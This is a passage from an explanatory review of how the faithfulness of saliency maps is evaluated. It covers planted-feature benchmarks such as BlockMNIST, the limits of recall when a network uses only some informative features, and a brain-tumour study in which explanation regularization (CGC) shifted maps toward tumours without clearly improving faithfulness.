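To confirm that the networks relied on the digit, Shah and colleagues set the patterned block to zero, and almost every prediction stayed the same. This supports their interpretation, but the network's confidence could have fallen even when the predicted class didn't change. When they made maps by covering small patches of the image, the maps for ordinary networks also highlighted the patterned block. The pattern may have had some influence on the score, even though it carried no information about the class. Measuring the change in probability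 would help settle this.

BlockMNIST would also be a good test for saliency-guided training and the consistency methods, because it takes little compute and a clean map could easily be wrong.

### Informative features that the network doesn't use

When experimenters plant a feature, they know it is informative, but they still have to show that the network used it. In the 5-by-5 images of Ross and colleagues, both the corners and the top row reveal the class, but the network used only the corners. If a test counted all seven pixels in those regions as correct, a perfect saliency map of that network would highlight only four of them, for a recall of 57%.

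The time series have far more redundancy. Suppose the noise in each value is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. A network could then identify the correct class 99.9% of the time by averaging ten informative values and ignoring the other 890 in a large block. A faithful map of this network would have a recall of about 1%. Precision is less affected, because any value that the network uses to recognize the class must be informative.

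This makes the recall results for saliency-guided training harder to interpret. Higher recall could mean that the maps reveal more of what the network uses, or that the network has started to use more of the block. To distinguish these, researchers could replace parts of the block with values from an example of the other class and measure how much the output changes. They would need to replace groups of values as well as single ones, because if the network averages many values, changing one barely affects the output.

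In BlockMNIST, only one block is informative, so an accurate network must use it. But we can't tell from the design which part of the digit the network uses. A 1 usually has ink in the middle and a 0 doesn't, so a network might rely on a few central pixels. A map that outlined the whole digit would then be unfaithful, even though it looked right.

Medical images have the same problem, even when experts have marked the disease. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) applied CGC to 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with one of three kinds of tumour. Radiologists had outlined every tumour, but the training didn't use the outlines. Earlier research had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted without the tumour, for example from the surrounding anatomy.

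| Measure | Ordinary | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Highest-scored pixel lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

CGC moved the maps towards the tumours, but of the three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences are also about the same size as the variation between test groups, and Akter and colleagues used only one random seed.

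For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, but less than 6% of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour. The networks may have recognized these scans by the anatomy around the gland, in which case a map that stayed inside the tumour outline would be wrong. Alternatively, the maps may be inaccurate, or too coarse for a small tumour. We can't tell from the outlines which explanation is right, because they don't show what the network used.
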